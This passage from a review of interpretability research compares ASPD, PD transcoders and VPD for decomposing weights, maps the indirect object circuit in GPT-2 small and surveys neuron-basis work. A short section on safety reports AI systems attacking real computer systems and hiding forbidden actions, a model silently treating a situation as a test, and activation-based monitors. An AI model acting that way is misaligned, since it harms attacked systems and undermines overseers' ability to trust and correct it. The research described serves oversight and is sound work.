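Ideally, each weight component would read or write only a few features. Testing this directly would take an intervention for every pair, and with 36,864 components and as many features there are about 1.4 billion pairs. ASPD avoids this by pairing each component with one feature from the start. An encoder turns the residual stream $r_t$ at token $t$ into a sparse code $a_t$, as in a sparse autoencoder. Entry $c$ of the code is the activation of feature $c$, and it also switches weight component $c$ on or off:

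$$g_{t,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{t,c} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat y_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the matrix and $\hat y_t$ is the reconstruction of its output. Suppose feature $c$ represents names. On "Mary" its activation is 3, so component $c$ is on. If $v_c^\top x_t$ is 2, the component writes $2u_c$. On "store" the feature is inactive, so the component writes nothing, even if $v_c^\top x_t$ is 1.5.

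Training minimizes two reconstruction errors:

$$L_{\text{ASPD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\|W x_t - \hat y_t\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{act}}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|r_t - d(a_t)\right\|^2$$

The first term trains the active components to reproduce what the matrix does. The second trains the code to describe the residual stream well enough for a decoder $d$ to reconstruct it. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because the encoder keeps a set number of features active on average, 32 per token in these experiments. For most matrices, $r_t$ is the residual stream just before the matrix. For an attention layer's output matrix, it is the stream just after the layer, because the matrix's input already mixes information from several tokens.

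A transcoder for a single weight matrix is a special case of ASPD in which every component reads the same direction as the encoder of its feature. The number $v_c^\top x_t$ then determines both whether the component is on and how strongly it writes, and the second error term is unnecessary. Cao and colleagues call this a PD Transcoder. The transcoders in attribution graphs instead imitate a whole MLP, including its nonlinearity. ASPD also allows a component to read a different direction from the encoder, so it could switch on for names in general and then read only their gender.

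### Tests on single matrices

Cao and colleagues compared these methods on one matrix from each of three models. They chose the first MLP matrix in GPT-2 small's first layer, the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen 3 8B. They also tried VPD with ASPD's first error term added, which the table calls the local loss. The intruder scores were as follows, where chance is 0.2:

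| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD's weight components were close to unreadable by this measure on the two larger models. They were also redundant on Gemma, where the sets of tokens that activated two components overlapped by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.03 for ASPD (1 means identical sets).

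The comparison may have been unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues trained every method on 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly 13 billion in VPD's original run. They also used the same coefficient for VPD's sparsity penalty on all three models, although it usually needs tuning for each one. However, VPD did no better when they adjusted the penalty automatically to reach the target sparsity. Ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised VPD's score on GPT-2 small to 0.53, about level with the PD Transcoder, but left it at 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. With both the local loss and this threshold, VPD reached 0.38 on Gemma, above the PD Transcoder's 0.29, so a signal at the matrix itself does seem to help. It is less clear that model size causes VPD's low scores, since each model contributed a different kind of matrix at a different depth.

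The editing test uses a separate sparse autoencoder, trained on the output of the same matrix. Cao and colleagues picked one of its features as a target and subtracted the weight components with the largest estimated effects on it from the matrix. They then measured how much of the total change in features fell on the target, and divided this by the result of removing equally many random components. A ratio of 1 is therefore no better than chance:

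| Method and number of targets | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD, one | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| PD Transcoder, one | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD, one | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ASPD, up to 50 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| PD Transcoder, up to 50 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| VPD, up to 50 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The ratios overstate how precise the edits are. For single targets in Qwen, only 5.3% of the change fell on the target with ASPD, 5.0% with the PD Transcoder and 2.0% with VPD. ASPD's ratio is higher mostly because its random edits are so imprecise. The test counts changes only at tokens where a target feature is active, and only at the output of the edited matrix, so it doesn't measure side effects on other text or on the model's predictions.

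### What ASPD gives up

ASPD has neither VPD's ablation losses nor the loss that makes the components add up to the original weights. Its components reproduce a matrix's output on typical text, but they need not be parts of the matrix.

The lookup table for the network with a single weight of 3 shows the difference. It fails VPD's test, but ASPD's reconstruction loss would not penalize it, since one component is on for each input and the output is always right. Each component equals 3, so subtracting one from the real weight would leave 0 and make all three outputs wrong.

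A similar problem can arise in a language model, because the switches exist only in the decomposition. Subtracting the "names" component from the matrix would remove $2u_c$ on "Mary", as intended, but also $1.5u_c$ on "store", where the decomposition has the component switched off. VPD's ablation losses penalize this kind of side effect. The editing test wouldn't detect it if the target feature were inactive on "store".

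Cao and colleagues left these losses out for practical reasons. When they added VPD's random-mask loss to the PD Transcoder, its intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. They couldn't add the adversarial loss without changing the architecture. Components that are safe to remove may be harder to read, or this combination of methods may need more work. ASPD's results are evidence of readable components with somewhat targeted effects, but they don't establish mechanistic faithfulness or show that VPD's stricter requirements can work in a large model.

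### The indirect object circuit in weight components

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small's layers. This produced 442,368 weight components, of which about 2,300 are active at each token. To find components that work together, they score each pair by

$$\text{Interact}(c_1,c_2) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,g_{t,c_2}\; g_{t,c_1}\,(v_{c_1}^\top x_t)\right]\; u_{c_1}^\top v_{c_2}$$

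The average covers many texts and tokens. Suppose $c_1$ writes with a strength of 4 at 10 out of 100 tokens, $c_2$ is on at 5 of those, and $u_{c_1}^\top v_{c_2}$ is 0.5. The average is 5 × 4 / 100 = 0.2, and the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the two were never on together, the score would be zero even if their directions matched closely. The score therefore guards against the interference that makes raw virtual weights misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer. The score can also miss interactions, because positive and negative contributions cancel in the average.

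Query and key components need a different formula, because neither takes the other's output as input. Cao and colleagues multiply the two components' strengths by the dot product of their write directions within the head.

They used these scores to look inside the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified for the indirect object task. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they found the following:

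| Kind of head | Attends from | Attends to | What the query and key components respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Tokens after a name; names |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | "John" in both places |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Names; tokens after a name |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | Prepositions; names, more strongly when repeated |
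| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Prepositions and the context around a name; names |

The heads also connect as expected. The duplicate token head writes a "repeated name" signal through one output component, and the induction head writes its signal through another. Each of these components is among its head's top four contributors to the value components that the S-inhibition head uses on the second "John". The S-inhibition head's output components then feed the queries of the name mover head. Analyzing components shows what information passes between the heads, whereas analyzing whole heads shows only which head affects which.

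To check the account, Cao and colleagues removed the main query and key components from the weights. The attention pattern at the relevant position weakened substantially, and in the induction head it disappeared. They also repeated a sequence of 60 random tokens in the same order and looked for components that were active only on the second copy. The induction component ranked fifth among those that take at least a quarter of their read direction from its head, but a component that only detects repeated tokens would also pass this test. In a second probe, which shuffled the repeated tokens, the duplicate token component ranked first.

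These checks support individual steps better than the circuit as a whole. The removals measured changes in attention, while the evidence about the final answer comes from gradient estimates. The researchers also started from the published map of the heads, so they didn't discover the circuit independently. They ignored the normalization between layers when computing the connections. Some labels match by design, because the query, key and value components in a layer share one code. For instance, the "John" query and "John" key components always switch on at the same tokens.

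The decomposition also failed to separate some mechanisms. The induction head should attend to the token after "John", but its component responds to tokens after any name. There is no component specific to "Mary" either. In the name mover head, the most influential value component responds to women and female names. It promotes female names and suppresses male ones, which is enough to choose between Mary and John but not between Mary and Anna. Cao and colleagues suggest that more components per matrix might reveal finer distinctions. They also found many components for tokens after a name, only a few of which mattered here. This may be the same feature splitting problem that occurs in transcoders.

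A simpler example comes from the MLP in GPT-2 small's layer 7. A component of the first matrix responds to news organizations such as NBC and Fox. It interacts most strongly with a component of the second matrix that is active in news contexts more generally and writes to features for papers and tabloids. The MLP thus seems to turn specific organizations into a general idea of news.

### Models with sparse weights

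Another way to get circuits made of weights is to force most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron keeps only a few connections. Gao and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), and the resulting circuits for simple tasks are small enough to read directly. But weight sparsity makes the models less capable for their size, and the circuits describe these specially trained models rather than ones already in use. Cao and colleagues list this kind of training among approaches that make weights interpretable by design.

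*Sparse weight decomposition for efficient circuit extraction* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a sparse representation of the weights in an existing model. Cao and colleagues consider its interpretability limited, but they did not test it.

### Shorter-term safety research

Scaling any of these methods to the largest models would take a lot of work, and some of the best-equipped teams now have other priorities. In December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted to nearer-term safety work. Complete accounts of how models work have proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss warning signs. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out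 why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar shift in priorities at Google DeepMind.

Other tools already help with such questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

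The case for continuing to work on weights is that a description of an activation doesn't identify what produced it or what to change. One of Lindsey's reasons is the need to anticipate how training, which changes weights, will affect a model's alignment. Cao and colleagues suggest using weight components to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. This could show which mechanisms changed, but they haven't tried it yet.

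### Neurons as ready-made weight components

Some researchers also think full accounts will be easier than expected, because neurons may be good enough parts. Each neuron corresponds to a rank-one piece of the MLP's second matrix, since it contributes its activation times one fixed column. These pieces add up exactly to the matrix and require no training. The usual objections are that neurons respond to unrelated things and that a model uses too many at once.

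In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the first problem mainly on flaws in early image models and weak tools for studying them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has inputs that look unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" for both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

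On the second objection, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, also from Goodfire) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and easy to describe. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen MLPs of each layer, the loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed at each token grew about twentyfold, so a full account of one prediction would get longer as models grow. Only MLPs have neurons, so attention layers would still need another kind of unit.
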